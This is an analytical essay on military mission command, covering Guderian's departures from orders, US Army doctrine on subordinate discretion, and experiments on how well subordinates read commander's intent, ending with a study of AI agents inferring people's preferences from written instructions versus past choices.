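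Sigg found that senior commanders, by contrast, insisted on their freedom of action and used it to go beyond the intent of their orders, or against it. He put this down to ambition, rivalry, resentment of higher authority and a tendency to overrate their local circumstances. In every operation he studied, they also exaggerated what an attack could achieve. He suspected a special "cavalry" or "tank mentality", but thought the question needed more research.

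Stahel, who has written a book about Guderian and three other panzer generals, broadly agrees, having found the same exaggerated faith in attack in his own research on the Eastern Front. But he doubts that tanks explain it, since many more German generals came from the infantry and artillery. He describes the whole army's culture as aggressive, with some arms more extreme than others. The panzer generals also fought one another for supplies, medals and promotion, and attacked their rivals in reports to higher headquarters. Superiors who relied on these reports to learn the situation therefore received accounts that each author had shaped for his own ends.

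Stahel also points out that Sigg's three divisions were mostly on the defensive. Units holding a line have telephone wires in place and superiors close by, so they have fewer occasions to act alone than units that are advancing. Balck's example suggests that a study of regiments in the French campaign might have found more independent action, since he was commanding only a regiment when he left Péronne. Even so, in Sigg's evidence the colonels and captains mostly did as they were told, while generals with staffs and telephones claimed the freedom to depart from orders. That is strange for an army that justified mission command by the junior officer's better view of the ground.

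### An aim that fits any plan

Stahel writes that by the Second World War, senior officers often followed their own operational preferences and justified this with the fabricated claim that their orders were "to destroy the enemy". The best-known examples are the panzer generals of 1940 and 1941.

An aim guides a subordinate only by ruling out some actions. The invented order to hold a bridge for a supply column ruled out leaving while wagons were still on the road, but an order to destroy the enemy rules out very little. In August 1941 a general could have tried to destroy the Red Army by marching on Moscow, where it would have to stand and fight, by surrounding the armies at Kiev, or by halting to bring up supplies for a stronger blow later. Each plan serves the aim under some assumptions about the Soviets, so the aim does not help him choose between them. He chooses for his own reasons,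 perhaps because he believes in speed or because a rival is on the next road, and then uses the aim to justify his choice.

The officer may do so sincerely, because his plan does serve the stated purpose. He does not have to claim, as an officer using the idealized reading would, that his commander would agree with him after more reflection. But because the plan fits the order, his superior cannot detect the substitution by comparing the two. The superior would have to know what the officer would have done under a different order. If the officer would have gone to Moscow anyway, the order did not determine his plan.

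The old German rule that inaction was worse than a mistake made it even easier to choose the bolder plan, because it gave unsure officers an official reason to attack.

In an article on leadership, Sigg argues that mission command "does not mean 'go ahead'" and works only if the superior states the aim and the objective unambiguously. The subordinate must know exactly what the superior wants and under what conditions. Greater clarity would have helped with List's permission, which was vague. It would have helped less with Kleist, who had said what the 24 hours were for, or with Hitler's directive, which ranked its objectives, because Guderian and Halder understood both well enough.

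A precise aim at least makes a departure easy to recognize, provided the superior learns of it in time. The cable at Soize matters because it kept Guderian's high command from following him by radio. German officers between the wars had asked whether radio made mission command less necessary by reducing the friction between levels of command that had justified independence. The better communications that Sigg found in his three divisions had largely had that effect. Guderian also had radio, but he chose the isolation that usually forces an officer to rely on his own reading of his superior's intent.

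### Whether boldness won the campaign

Guderian's defenders can answer that he was right. France fell in six weeks, and if he had obeyed Kleist, the French might have had time to build a new front. He knew of about eight French infantry divisions assembling near Paris, and reckoned that their commander would not move until he knew exactly where the Germans were, so the tanks had to keep moving to leave him uncertain. *Victory in the West 1940*, Quarterly Review's discussion of Frieser's book, reports a similar judgment by the historian Günter Roth, whose preface to the book credited the success to Guderian and to Hitler, who had pushed through the plan despite Halder's early opposition.

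The argument has some force, particularly because Frieser (2013) holds in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that the German victory was not inevitable and that the French had a solid military system and a sound plan. A day or two may therefore have mattered a great deal. Nobody can say whether the Allies would have escaped or only been defeated later if Guderian had fully observed the halt of 17 May.

This is a stronger defence of Guderian than of mission command. In a Canadian study, Rickard argues that people overrate decentralized decisions with little supervision as an explanation of German performance, in defeat as well as in victory. Ångström praises Sigg for separating mission command from the outcome of the battle, a caution that applies to Guderian as much as to François. Ångström also notes that historians usually count only the harm done by tight control, such as missed chances, whereas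 Sigg showed that independence also caused needless losses and delayed larger attacks.

Pöhlmann thinks that Guderian's unrestrained initiative worked only while the Germans had surprise and fought weaker opponents, and that this ended with the invasion of the Soviet Union. If so, Guderian owed part of his success in France to conditions he did not create and could not count on again. The army drew a different lesson, promoting him to colonel general in July 1940, two months after Kleist had accepted his resignation, and giving him a much larger command for the invasion of Russia.

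## How current United States doctrine limits discretion

The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* treats Guderian partly as a warning. It recounts how German columns ran into trouble on the narrow Ardennes roads in May 1940 because junior leaders ignored the march plan. On the second morning, Kleist told his commanders that offenders would face the death penalty if things got worse. The manual suggests that Guderian might have had more support after crossing the Meuse if he had been less difficult beforehand.

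The manual, Army Doctrine Publication 6-0, dates from July 2019 and does not seem to have been replaced. *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (War on the Rocks, March 2025) still listed the same seven principles as Army doctrine: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The Army has since closed the centre responsible for the doctrine. Its staff and duties moved to a larger command in June 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* (2026). Some of the manual's vocabulary is also dated, but the rules on discretion do not depend on it.

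### What the commander has to state

The commander's intent has to let subordinates act "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". It states the purpose and the end state, and may list key tasks for the force as a whole, such as controlling certain ground. Commanders write it themselves and, if they can, deliver it in person so that subordinates can ask questions. The Army thinks anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, because soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

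Each commander's intent must also fit within the intent of the commander two levels above him. A captain therefore needs to know what his brigade commander wants as well as what his battalion commander wants. Suppose the battalion commander wants the bridge held until the wagons cross, and the brigade commander wants the wagons to reach a division that is running out of ammunition. If the bridge collapses, the captain can no longer carry out the battalion commander's intent, but if he knows the brigade commander's, he can look for a ford where the wagons can cross.

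This arrangement assumes that the two intents agree. If they conflict, the captain could appeal past his immediate superior to the brigade commander, much as Japanese officers appealed past theirs to the emperor. But the brigade commander can clarify his intent by radio.

American regulations contained much of this before the Army adopted the German idea by name. The field service regulations of 1939 kept the 1905 rule against trespassing on the subordinate's province, and added that an order must suit the recipient's understanding. The 1941 edition warned every soldier that inaction would bring more severe censure than an error of judgment, a ranking the Germans had adopted in 1906. It also told commanders to judge their decisions by whether they would further their superior's intentions.

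### When a subordinate must depart from his orders

Under disciplined initiative, the Army expects subordinates to follow their orders and the plan until they realize that these no longer suit the situation. This may happen because the enemy has done something unforeseen, a more serious threat has appeared, or an opportunity offers a better chance of success than the original plan. Subordinates must then adjust their actions within the commander's intent and report when they can. The Army says they are "required, not just permitted" to do this.

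Before acting, a subordinate must consider whether the action will further the higher commander's intent and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the coordination of the whole operation. The second is harder to judge because the disruption affects units he cannot see. Kameke could judge the value of the ridge at Saarbrücken, but he was badly placed to judge how a battle there would affect Moltke's encirclement.

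Major General J. Lawton Collins handled this difficulty well in March 1945. His VII Corps had orders to meet the American Ninth Army near Paderborn to surround the Ruhr, but the Germans were defending Paderborn strongly. Collins contacted the Ninth Army's commander and suggested meeting at Lippstadt, farther west. The two forces met there on 1 April and trapped nearly 350,000 soldiers. The new meeting place still served the purpose of his orders, and Collins had first consulted the officer whose plans the change would affect most.

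If a subordinate has time before departing from his orders, he tries to tell his commander what has changed and what he recommends. He must depart from them without asking first when he cannot reach the commander or when an opportunity will soon pass. If he is unsure whether to call or act, he should act, provided he can do so within the commander's intent.

The American rule is looser than the German test of a fundamental change of situation, which requires both urgency and a lack of contact. The American rule requires only one of the two, and it favours action when an officer is unsure whether to call his commander first. It doesn't help an officer who is unsure what his commander intended, even though that officer decides whether his action falls within the intent.

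The Army illustrates initiative with the paratroopers who jumped into Sicily on the night of 9 July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered the 3,400 men far from their drop zones. Small groups cut telephone lines, blocked roads and attacked whatever enemy they found, and some German reports put their numbers at ten times the real figure. The rule for lost contact suits this case unusually well because the men were there to shield the landing beaches. Almost any attack inland helped, and a group that chose badly mainly endangered itself. The risk is greater when a corps commander follows the same rule, because he can commit tens of thousands of people before anyone corrects him.

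### Reporting an intention

Subordinates should, as far as possible, report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically refuses. The U.S. Navy calls a similar practice command by negation. It saves time because the commander needs to speak only to object.

On 17 January 1991, the day after the air campaign against Iraq began, Lieutenant General Frederick Franks of VII Corps heard by radio that 55 Iraqi tanks had crossed the Kuwaiti border and were fighting Egyptian troops. Within seconds his aviation commander, who had been listening, reported he had alerted two battalions of attack helicopters. The commander of the nearest cavalry regiment also called to say he had ordered a unit forward to find the enemy. Franks could easily have stopped the helicopters, since alerting them did not commit anyone to an attack.

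On the evening of 16 May 1940, Guderian sent a radio message in much the same form, announcing that he would continue the pursuit the next morning. Kleist refused to allow it. Under the American rule, Guderian would then have had to halt unless something new happened, and he could not have used List's permission for a reconnaissance to send his whole corps forward.

The practice depends on subordinates reporting their intentions early enough that the commander can still easily refuse. An officer who announces an attack as his tanks cross the start line has technically reported his intention, but his commander is in something like the position of the Japanese cabinet in 1931, which learned of the army's operations in Manchuria after they had begun.

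### What the commander keeps for himself

Commanders decide how much authority to delegate and which decisions to keep for themselves. The Army bars them from delegating several things, including their intent, the unit's mission statement and the list of information they most need to make decisions. Subordinates may therefore choose their method but may not change the aim. This formally forbids what the panzer generals did in 1941, though it would not have made their conduct easier to detect.

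Subordinates answer to their commander for how they use their authority, but the commander stays responsible for the results. The Army tells commanders to deal with risks themselves as far as possible, including ethical ones, before those risks reach their subordinates. Commanders must also supervise, even when their orders leave subordinates wide discretion.

Under Army doctrine, a commander should support subordinates who make honest mistakes, particularly in training, but not those who act outside his intent, show poor judgment that endangers lives or the mission, keep repeating a mistake, or violate the Army's ethical code. The exception for poor judgment is open to interpretation, since nearly every decision in combat endangers lives, and a decision tends to look worse after people have died. A subordinate may therefore learn only afterwards whether he had his commander's support.

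Commanders also decide how tightly to control an operation. The Army tells them to consider the enemy, the risk, the need for units to act together, limits imposed by higher headquarters, the rules of engagement, and any legal or ethical ambiguity. They also consider their unit's training, cohesion, trust and shared understanding. Breaching a minefield or crossing a river needs close control, while a pursuit needs much less. By this standard, Guderian should have been controlled closely in the Ardennes and more loosely after he crossed the Meuse. Even under close control, subordinates must use initiative when an order stops making sense.

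### Boundaries, rules of engagement and the law

Commanders draw some limits on the map. A boundary marks where one unit's ground ends, and a unit normally needs its neighbour's agreement before it moves or fires across it. Units use phase lines to report their progress and coordinate their movement, and a commander may order them to stop at one. These symbols are binding, but the Army wants commanders to draw them so that units can still use them as common reference points if the plan changes.

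Rules of engagement state when, where and against whom troops may use force. An officer cannot widen them by appealing to his commander's purpose. American rules still preserve a commander's right and duty to defend his unit.

A commander can check how a subordinate has understood an order by having him explain his plan before the operation. Ulysses Grant did this by letter on 4 April 1864, when he told William Sherman that he wanted Joseph Johnston's Confederate army broken up, left the method to him, and asked to see his plan as early as possible. Sherman replied on 10 April with a specific plan and restated the purpose in his own words, saying he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. Grant's letter, as the Army quotes it, did not mention preventing Johnston from sending troops elsewhere, so Sherman had shown that he understood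 the whole campaign and not just his part in it.

A commander can remove a subordinate he has lost confidence in, whether for being too cautious or too rash. On 4 April 2003, during the advance on Baghdad, Major General James Mattis removed Colonel Joe Dowdy from command of a Marine regiment that Mattis thought was moving too slowly.

Military law also punishes disobedience. Under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court martial can convict a soldier who wilfully disobeys a superior officer's lawful command, and in wartime it can sentence him to death. Courts generally presume that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a soldier who refuses does so at his own risk. The presumption does not cover a plainly criminal order. A soldier who obeys such an order cannot use it as a defence if he knew it was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. Lieutenant William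 Calley said he was following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, and a court martial convicted him of murder in 1971.

This law does not easily accommodate disciplined initiative. An officer who departs from an order in good faith can argue that his commander's intent required it, but that argument depends on whether his commander, and possibly a court, interprets the intent as he did.

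### Nuclear weapons and the wider pattern

Only the president can order American forces to use nuclear weapons. A missile crew checks that an order is authentic and carries it out. The crew has no authority to fire without an order, even if it believes that firing would serve the president's purpose. At least two people must act together to fire. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that a local commander could not use them without a code from higher command.

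In *The Trouble with Mission Command*, Hill and Niemi (2017) extend the point to conventional forces. They think it naive for local commanders to expect full discretion when a bad decision might start a nuclear war, as it might have during the 1962 naval blockade of Cuba.

The limits are easiest to compare by asking what a subordinate should do when he cannot reach his superior:

| Decision | Who normally makes it | What the subordinate does without contact |
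|---|---|---|
| How to carry out a task | The subordinate | Carries on |
| Whether to depart from the plan | The subordinate, after proposing it if he has time | Acts within the intent and reports later |
| Whether to fire across a boundary | The subordinate and his neighbour together | Tries to reach the neighbour first |
| Whether to use force beyond the rules of engagement | The authority that issued the rules | Stays within them, but may defend his unit |
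| Whether to use a nuclear weapon | The president | Does not fire |
| Whether to commit a plain crime | Nobody | Refuses |

Subordinates have less discretion as the possible harm becomes graver and harder to undo. A captain has more freedom in choosing a road than a gunner has in firing near a neighbouring battalion, because the captain can turn round after a mistake. When no orders come, a subordinate has reason to act on ordinary decisions but to wait if the decision involves nuclear weapons.

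There are exceptions at both ends of the scale. Killing an enemy soldier is irreversible, yet privates decide to do it every day. The Army can delegate this decision because superiors have already decided whom soldiers may kill, and a soldier who waited for permission might die first. At the other extreme, President Eisenhower in the 1950s authorized some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they were attacked and could not reach him in time. An attack on Washington might have left nobody able to give the order, which is the same problem that mission command solves for a captain. Any such arrangement today would be secret.

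### Central Baghdad, 7 April 2003

Colonel David Perkins commanded the 2nd Brigade of the 3rd Infantry Division during the invasion of Iraq. On 5 April one of his armoured battalions fought its way through south-western Baghdad to the airport, in a raid that soldiers called a "thunder run". His superiors then ordered a second, larger raid for 7 April. By most accounts they expected him to drive in, show that American tanks could enter the city at will, and leave the same day. Accounts differ on how far Lieutenant General William Wallace, the corps commander, expected him to go.

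Perkins wanted to stay. The Iraqi information minister had claimed that Iraqi troops had driven off the first raid, and a second withdrawal would have seemed to confirm the minister's claim. Perkins interpreted the order by its purpose. If the raid was meant to show that the government had lost control of its capital, leaving would undo much of the effect.

By mid-morning two of his battalions held the government district beside the Tigris. A third was fighting to keep the highway interchanges behind them open, and a missile had hit his headquarters south of the city. The tanks could stay overnight only if trucks brought fuel and ammunition up that highway.

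Perkins had working communications and a few hours to spare, so he asked for permission to stay. His division commander, Major General Buford Blount, supported the request, and Wallace agreed. The convoy lost men and vehicles in an ambush but got through. The brigade stayed, and organized control of the city collapsed within two days.

Perkins observed the most important limit on his discretion by preparing to stay but leaving the final decision to his superiors. He kept the option of withdrawing while they considered it. He chose his positions and shifted troops to the interchanges on his own authority, and nobody at corps headquarters could have made decisions like these as well.

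The rules of engagement worked less well the next day, when a tank crew from the brigade fired across the river at the Palestine Hotel and killed two journalists. The crew believed that someone there was spotting for Iraqi guns, and a military investigation found that it had acted within the rules. Officers higher up knew that journalists were using the hotel, but they had not passed down this information, which the crew needed and apparently lacked.

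In the manual, Perkins credits the success of the thunder runs to superiors who "established clear intent in their orders and trusted their subordinates' judgment". That trust probably explains why they agreed so quickly to let him stay. But the decision to stay is weak evidence for acting without permission, since Perkins asked first and two generals approved.

### Doctrine and daily practice

Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, two retired colonels, complained soon after the 2019 manual appeared that Army leaders use mission command in the field and abandon it in garrison. In War Room, the Army War College's online journal, they described reviewing 52 research projects in which students named bureaucracy among the obstacles to mission command. One example is a risk worksheet that soldiers had to complete before they could travel for leisure. Orsi and Mundell blame distrust and aversion to risk,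 which they trace to officers' fear for their careers. When something goes wrong, they write, the Army tends to create a checklist and require more people to approve the next case.

Student projects are a poor measure of how common this is, because officers who choose the subject may well be the dissatisfied ones. The Army wants officers to practise initiative at their home base, where mistakes do little harm, though a defender of tight control can argue that few of the reasons for delegating apply in a place with telephones, time and no enemy. An officer who has spent years asking permission to run a rifle range is unlikely to become decisive on his first day in combat.

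### How much to delegate

Other critics think the Army's advocates of mission command want too much delegation. Lythgoe (2020), in *Beyond Auftragstaktik*, argues against the view that commanders should always push decisions as far down as possible. His main evidence comes from Israel's wars. In the Suez war of 1956, Israeli brigades fought almost independently, with little more than mission orders and a statement of intent. They often failed to support one another, and units repeatedly fired on their own side. Israel then gave divisions and corps more control, and it won decisively in 1967.

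In 1967 the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the first morning, which would have helped under almost any system of command, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the command system. Lythgoe's better evidence comes from within that campaign. One Israeli division improvised as it advanced along the Sinai coast while another carried out a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position, and both succeeded.

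Lythgoe also argues that a statement of intent loses its value as a battle goes on, because the commander bases it on a forecast of events. As events depart from the forecast, officers who started with the same understanding fill the gaps differently, and their actions diverge. He proposes renewing that understanding through a repeating cycle in which the commander coordinates his units and issues his intent, subordinates use their initiative and report, and the commander adjusts his control. He concedes that officers already do all of this, but he wants to change the habit of treating reports as micromanagement.

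Lythgoe is equally critical of commanders who control too much. He says they often mistake uncertainty for danger and tighten control when the situation is unclear, which is when local decisions are most useful. He also objects to delegating less out of distrust, since a commander's doubts about his captains do not make the enemy more predictable. The Army, by contrast, lists trust among the factors that should determine the level of control. Lythgoe is right that tighter control will not fix an army that cannot trust its officers. But a commander who must attack tomorrow with an inexperienced captain cannot train him overnight, and closer supervision may be the best he can do.

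Hill and Niemi want to stop treating delegation as the default. Under their "flexive command", the person who best understands the situation should make each decision, wherever he is, if he can make it in time. They consider how quickly decisions must follow one another, how complex the problem is, how difficult communication is, and what failure would mean politically and strategically. Distant experts may be better placed to solve a difficult technical problem, as when the Apollo 13 astronauts needed engineers on the ground to help them devise an air filter. Other solutions come from subordinates. A soldier in Normandy suggested fitting tanks with steel prongs to break through hedgerows, and the army copied the idea.

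The Army has since accepted part of Hill and Niemi's argument, which addressed an earlier edition of its doctrine. In 2019 it defined mission command as delegating decisions in a way "appropriate to the situation". But their proposal is hard to apply in practice because someone must first decide who understands the situation best. At Tannenberg, François and Ludendorff could each reasonably have named himself. If the senior officer decides, he may well choose himself too often.

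### Whether better communications remove the need

Hill and Niemi's most radical argument is that mission command is a legacy of slow communications. A modern commander can watch a distant fight on a screen and may also see electronic signals that the soldiers there cannot detect. If he has better information than the captain on the scene and can reach him at once, much of the old case for letting the captain decide disappears.

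This is partly right, since Perkins could ask Blount for a decision in the middle of a battle and Hentsch could not ask Moltke. But more information also takes more time to handle. Lythgoe notes that technology has led headquarters to want a constant supply of reports from junior commanders, and the U.S. Army warns that excessive demands for information discourage initiative and damage trust. A general also cannot tell from an overhead view of a street whether the company in it is too exhausted to go on.

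An enemy can also cut the connection, so the Army tells commanders to assume that he will and to write orders that still work without it. According to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026), the Army admits in guidance released in October 2026 that its communications system "remains overly reliant on vulnerable space-based links". Large headquarters have become easy targets as well. DVIDS's *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (2026), a video from the military's media service, explains the Army's plan to break them up into networks of smaller posts.

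Hill and Niemi accept that forces must be ready to fight when cut off from headquarters. This weakens their case for central control, because officers who let headquarters decide whenever the network is working will get little practice at making decisions themselves when it fails.

Hill and Niemi have a more serious doubt, which better radios would not resolve. Mission command assumes that a subordinate who knows the intent will do roughly what his commander would have done with the same information. They think this assumption is wishful, because military talent is rare and officers of varying ability will read the same situation differently. They cite famous generals as evidence but give no measurements, although researchers had already tested how closely officers' decisions matched their commanders' intent.

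## Experiments on how accurately subordinates read intent

Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000) reported an experiment on the assumption that Hill and Niemi call wishful. In four active-duty American battalions, company commanders did what their battalion commanders wanted about half the time, or a third of the time on a stricter count.

Battles are poor evidence of how accurately subordinates read intent. François and Ludendorff each had reports the other lacked, and Guderian had plans of his own. In the experiment, commander and subordinate read the same report, and no one could earn military honors by ignoring his orders.

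### The four battalions

The study involved four company commanders from each of four battalions. Two of the battalions were armoured, one was mechanized infantry and one was a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. The order came from a real exercise at the Army's National Training Center in California. He and his staff had a week to write a battalion order with a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to him. The company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders. Only the battalion commanders and their operations officers knew that the study was about intent.

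An investigator read all the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something stopped the companies from carrying out their task, but they could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, the companies had easily finished the task and had to decide what to do next. The researchers judged that the battalion commander's intent contained enough to guide the companies in both cases.

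Each battalion commander read the two reports and explained what he expected his company commanders to do. The company commanders then read the same reports and reasoned aloud on video. *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) adds that the battalion commanders watched the tapes and judged whether each response matched their own. Former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers.

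The experiment therefore tested the informed-commander reading. Unusually, the superior already knew how the situation had changed and had given his answer.

### From 17 matches to 11

Sixteen company commanders with two reports each made 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the responses, or 53%.

Shattuck then removed six of the matches. In three, the company commander stayed where he was, as his superior wanted, but only because he had misread the report. In the other three, his decision differed substantially from his superior's, but the superior had accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34%.

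Removing the three coincidences makes sense, because an officer who is right by mistake will probably be wrong next time. Removing the other three is more doubtful. The battalion commander is the authority on his own intent, and mission command expects subordinates to find methods he would not have chosen. He may have been lenient with his own officers, but he may also have seen that a different action would achieve his intent. If those three count as matches, the total is 14 of 32, or 44%.

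The published accounts mention no similar check on the 15 responses that the battalion commanders rejected. Some of these might have served the commander's purpose as well as his own answer did, but checking only the matches could lower the score and not raise it.

### What the company commanders did

The successful subordinates first established where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting. American doctrine calls for much the same approach.

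The unsuccessful subordinates generally did not mention the intent statement. Some made tactical errors. One decided to move his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have hit it in the flank on the way. Others failed to account for the enemy's position, which they had been told. A few would not act until they had more information. Some kept to their assigned task when a major event next to them threatened the battalion's purpose, as the 13th Division did when it camped at Völklingen. In some cases the subordinate and his commander also disagreed about what a standard term such as "delay" meant.

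Only some of these mismatches are failures to understand the commander. An officer can know exactly what his superior wants and still misjudge how long it takes to move a company. The match rate therefore measures both tactical skill and the ability to read intent, and nobody has separated the two. It is also unclear how much consulting the intent statement helps, because the officers who did so may have been better officers to begin with.

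Almost all the errors came from caution or a lack of competence. Unlike Guderian, none of the company commanders went further than their superiors wanted, probably because they had little to gain from doing so while talking to a camera. The experiment provides evidence about honest misunderstanding, but little evidence about how often officers replace their commander's purpose with their own.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between a week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. This casts doubt on some armies' expectation that officers will learn how their commander thinks by working with him. But with only 16 officers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

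### How much weight the figures can bear

Eleven matches in 32 episodes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 52% if the episodes were independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each company commander appears twice and one badly written intent statement could spoil all eight episodes in a battalion.

The experiment also had no control group, such as company commanders who knew their tasks but had not seen the intent statement. If that group had matched their superiors a third of the time from training and common sense, the statement would have added nothing, whereas 34% would look quite good if they had almost never matched.

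The standard also has a weakness. Subordinates' answers were compared with their battalion commander's, but his own answers may have varied from day to day, and a subordinate cannot reliably match answers that change. Nobody asked the battalion commanders the same questions a month later, so their consistency is unknown.

The experiment still casts doubt on armies' reliance on having subordinates brief their plans back to their commander. Every company commander had done this with the battalion commander, as Sherman did with Grant, and the misunderstandings appeared anyway. Such a briefing shows whether an officer has understood the plan, but it may not show what he will do when the plan fails.

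### Imparting presence

Shattuck and Woods partly blame how commanders write their intent. The statements in the study often included a very specific method. Such a method helps an officer while it remains workable, or if somebody has prepared an alternative. Once something unforeseen rules it out, he needs to know which results would be acceptable, which a detailed method does not specify.

Shattuck gives an example from the National Training Center. A brigade commander who was proud of his intent statements wrote a long one that told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify a mission at a briefing, the brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, pointed to one task and said that if it went wrong, the main force would not get through. His spoken answer was arguably a better statement of intent than the written one.

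Besides better wording, Shattuck wanted commanders to "impart presence", by which he meant teaching subordinates to decide as the commander would if he could see the situation through their eyes. He recommended that a commander start on his first day, say what he values and reward it. The commander should also set the limits within which subordinates may choose their own method, and explain his decisions and how he reached them. Shattuck also advised checking often that subordinates use terms as the commander does, and allowing for differences between individuals.

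The training he proposed repeated the experiment and added a discussion at the end. It needed only a video camera, a recorder and a television. The unit's second-in-command writes three to five situation reports in which the plan has failed or succeeded too well, but the intent still applies. The commander reasons aloud about each report on tape, and so does every subordinate. They then watch the tapes together and look for differences in their reasoning, even where they chose the same action. Those differences would reveal the kind of coincidental match that the battalion commanders had accepted.

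The four battalion commanders found the exercise worthwhile. Shattuck predicted that it would improve matters dramatically, but he had not tested whether a unit did better the second time.

### Later studies

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani, 2014) reports the closest test of the training, with 166 soldiers in 49 teams. This version replaced the video equipment with a folding pocket card. The leader describes a situation, asks a series of "what if" questions, and discusses with his subordinates why their answers do or do not fit his intent. One sample situation concerned a soldier on deployment whose wife had been seen flirting in a bar.

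After 45 to 75 minutes of discussion, the subordinates' answers matched their leader's significantly better than before, and 70% of participants said they had learned something about his intent. But the study had no comparison group, so an hour's talk about anything might have had some of the same effect. In some groups the researchers had picked the leader at random that day, and people who have just met have the most to learn about one another. The study makes it plausible that discussion helps, but the researchers took the second measurement immediately afterwards, so they did not show that the benefit would last until a battle.

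In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (2007), Winner, Freeman and colleagues used a simulated law enforcement task to test the wording of the intent statement. They asked subordinates to rank the possible actions and calculated how closely each ranking agreed with the commander's, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. This is fairer than counting matches. A subordinate who swaps the commander's first two choices out of four scores 0.8 on the usual formula, but would count as a mismatch under Shattuck's method.

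When the mission changed unexpectedly, subordinates agreed more with a commander who had stated the values he used to rank actions than with one who had named his preferred actions. This supports the criticism of over-specific intent statements. In the invented bridge case, an officer could still use "the wagons matter more than the company's vehicles" after the bridge had collapsed, but might not be able to use "block the northern road first."

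In October 2006, the United States and Singapore ran a simulated peace enforcement operation that provided a rough test for the debate over communications. Thomas, Pierce and colleagues showed officers statements about the operation and asked whether each was true (*Interpreting Commander's Intent*, 2007). One true statement was that sharing information with aid organizations fitted the commander's intent to avoid civilian casualties. In the first run, the officers had e-mail, text chat and face-to-face meetings. In the second, different officers also had video conferencing and shared maps and documents.

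The researchers scored the answers with a measure called d′. It compares how often a person accepts true statements with how often he accepts false ones:

d′ = z(share of true statements accepted) − z(share of false statements accepted)

Here z converts a proportion to its position on the normal curve. Someone who is guessing scores zero. The average score was 1.35 in the first run and 0.49 in the second, so the group with the better equipment did worse. For a person with no bias towards either answer, these scores correspond to about 75% and 60% correct.

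The difference between the groups may not be due to the equipment. About two-thirds of the first group had served in peace operations before, compared with less than a fifth of the second. The first commander also had a stronger presence and made one officer solely responsible for ensuring that everyone understood his intent. The statements tested knowledge of events as well as intent, and they changed as the exercise went on. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers, so a commander who asked his staff whether they had understood him would have learned little from the reply.

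### Choices and written instructions

A person who gives a task to an AI agent has a similar problem. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent may buy a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out. Ellis and Huang examine whether an agent learns more about a person's wishes from written instructions or from past choices.

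The 267 subjects were American adults recruited online. Each chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They then chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agent's. Real money depended on both their own choices and the agent's, so they had good reason to write clearly.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One copy saw only the person's 13 earlier choices, and another saw only the written instruction. The first correctly predicted 74% of the new choices and the second 71%, a small but statistically robust difference. With no information about the person, the model got 65% right, so the instruction added only six percentage points. With just two past choices from the more difficult pairs, the model did as well as it did with the instruction.

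The problem was mostly in how the subjects wrote their instructions. When Claude wrote the instruction from the same 13 choices, another copy using that text reached 73%, about the same as with the choices themselves. Claude's versions averaged 1,546 characters and the subjects' 239, so part of the advantage may come from saying more. Still, the result shows that written instructions could have conveyed the information. Ellis and Huang cite 2025 work by Imas and colleagues, which also found that people differ greatly in how well they can state their preferences to an agent, and that this affects the outcomes they get.

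Instructions worked particularly badly for people whose choices were inconsistent in ways that standard economic theory does not allow. A common example is preferring a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but switching to the larger prize when both chances are cut to a quarter, 25% and 20%. Each additional inconsistency of this kind was associated with a fall of 4.1 percentage points in the accuracy of the agent that read the instruction, and 2.6 points for the agent that saw the choices. A plausible reason is that such preferences are complicated to describe, and people may not know they have them.

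The subjects could not tell which method suited them. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 56% picked the better one, excluding ties, which is not statistically different from chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong.

### When words and conduct disagree

The two copies of Claude made different predictions in a quarter of cases. When given both the instruction and the past choices, Claude sided with the instruction in 67% of these cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which otherwise produced similar results, did so in 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the gap, but the experiment did not test this.

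It is hard to say which model behaved better. Past choices predict what a person will do next, and the experiment scores models on that prediction. But a person who writes "avoid big risks" after a run of gambles may be trying to stop gambling. An agent that keeps gambling for him would score well but disobey him. An officer would have the same difficulty if his general, known for bold attacks, ordered a cautious one. Doctrine binds the officer to the stated intent, so the general's habits help only where that intent leaves a gap.

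### Why the percentages are not comparable

It would be a mistake to conclude that an AI agent with a match rate of 71% reads people better than company commanders with 53% or 34%. The tasks differ too much:

| | Company commanders | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Any action open to a company | One of two lotteries |
| Score without guidance | Unknown | 65% |
| Standard | The superior's expected action, as he judged the match | The choice the person actually made |
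| New situation | Upsets the plan | Resembles the earlier choices |
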